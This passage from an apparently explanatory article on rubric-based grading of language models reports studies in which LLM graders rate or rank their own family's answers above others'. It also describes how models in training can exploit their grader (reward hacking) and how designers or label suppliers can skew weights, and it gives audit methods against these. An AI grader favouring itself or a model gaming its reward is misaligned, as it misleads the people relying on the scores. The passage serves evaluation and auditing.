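Learning the weights shifts the opportunity to manipulate them to whoever supplies the preferences. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 70 percent of the time when two answers differ only in length, and the more accurate one 80 percent of the time when they differ only in accuracy. Logistic regression gives length a coefficient of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and accuracy ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Length therefore gets 38 percent of the weight, though nobody decided that it should count. A company that supplied many of the labels could produce the same effect on purpose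 by preferring answers in the style of its own products.

Training a model on these scores would soon make its answers longer, because length is easier to add than accuracy. Its answers would also differ from those in the labelled data, so the fitted weights may no longer apply to them. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of reward models that many graders fitted to labels become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes.

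### Graders that favour their own family

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than they deserve. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested it first on criteria that software can check. In a coding benchmark where each criterion was a test the program had to pass, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Most other graders also showed the bias, though usually far less. In a test of simple instructions, such as "use no commas", the effect was statistically clear for only two of twelve graders.

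HealthBench fixes its weights and hides them from the grader. On this benchmark, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100 relative to how it treated other models. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points, while the Llama graders showed no strong preference for themselves. The baseline for these comparisons was a majority vote of five graders, not doctors' judgments. Since no grader could see or change the weights, all of this bias entered through the criterion scores. The bias was stronger on criteria that penalize faults, so raising the weights of those criteria, as in the padding remedy, could also magnify self-preference.

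A grader's rankings can reveal a preference that its scores do not. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored all eight unlabelled answers on five criteria and ranked them, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores. On average, a grader ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other graders ranked the same answer. The gap was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

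GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. It may score all answers strictly, in which case its own could still get its highest scores. Or it may have weighted the criteria to favour its own answers when ranking. Recomputing the ranking from its scores would distinguish these explanations.

The rubric made almost no difference, since the average was 1.26 positions without one. Hiding the authors' names doesn't help much either, because revealing them reduced the preference by 0.09 positions. The results show that graders disagree in their own favour, but they don't show how often graders are wrong, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

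Sighted weighting would let a grader favour its own model family through the weights as well as the marks, by giving more weight to whatever those models do best. Blind weighting could also help the family. A preference for thoroughness may lead a model both to write thorough answers and to give completeness a heavy weight before it reads any. This would be a stable bias rather than rationalization.

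A developer can reduce the problem by having one model family set the weights and others mark the answers. In the simple-instructions test, a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Banning graders from marking their own answers isn't enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a panel can still include models from the same family as the model that wrote the answer.

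### The designer of the rubric

Fixed weights give the designer the most direct control. A company can test its model and its rivals' models, see which criteria its own does best on, and then weight those criteria most heavily. The published rubric will look the same as one written in good faith. The remedy is to publish the weights, or deposit a dated copy with someone independent, before testing begins.

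When a grader chooses the weights, the designer can still influence them by rewording the instructions or generating new rubrics until one gives the desired result. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of putting the favoured model first, five attempts have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one rubric that does. Even if every attempt is blind and honest, publishing only the one that worked introduces bias. With learned weights, the designer can select among sets of labels in the same way.

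### What an auditor can check

Some manipulation leaves evidence in the grading record, and some shows up only when an auditor runs the grader again:

| Arrangement | Who can exploit it | What trace remains | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Designers, and models that learn what pays | Weights and totals are on record; padding shows in the answers | When the weights were set, and how trained answers fare without the rubric |
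| Learned weights | Suppliers of labels, designers who select them, and trained models | The weights may show a taste for length or style | Whether weights fitted to other people's labels agree |
| Blind grader-chosen weights, total from code | Designers who rerun the grader, authors who predict the weights, and graders through their marks | Rejected rubrics, if the developer keeps them | Whether fresh runs give similar weights, and other graders similar marks |
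| Sighted grader-chosen weights, total from code | All of these, plus authors through their text and graders through the weights | Each record looks consistent on its own | Whether the weights change when only an answer's wording changes |
| Verdict written by the grader | The same parties, and graders can also ignore the weights | Often only the verdict and a short explanation | Whether the verdict matches any recorded marks and weights |

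Weights that the grader chooses after seeing the answers are the hardest to audit from records alone, so the auditor needs the same version of the grader and the original answers and instructions.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to check whether a model in training is exploiting its grader, without using a second grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In four runs, this measure tracked the stronger graders' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. If it stops improving while the reward keeps rising, the model may have started to exploit the grader.

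Designers can also publish the range of weights under which a ranking holds. Suppose model X leads model Y by 0.06 on accuracy but trails by 0.02 on clarity and 0.03 on completeness. X wins whenever accuracy has more than a third of the weight, and Y wins whenever it has less than a quarter. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between clarity and completeness. Readers can then decide whether they accept the weights that produce the ranking, regardless of the designer's motive.

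The same calculation works with limits on each weight. Suppose experts would accept 35 to 50 percent for accuracy and 20 to 40 percent for each of the others. To find X's smallest lead, an auditor gives every criterion its minimum, then assigns the spare weight up to each criterion's limit, starting with those on which X does worst. The weights are then 35 percent for accuracy, 25 for clarity and 40 for completeness, and X leads by 0.021 − 0.005 − 0.012 = 0.004. Starting with X's best criteria instead gives its largest lead, 0.018. If each question has its own criteria, the auditor can group them into categories and vary the category weights.

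The range is calculated from the criterion scores as given, so it can't show whether a grader scores models from its own family generously. The bonus GPT-5 gives itself on HealthBench would be 0.046 on this scale, more than twice X's largest lead under any weights the experts would accept.
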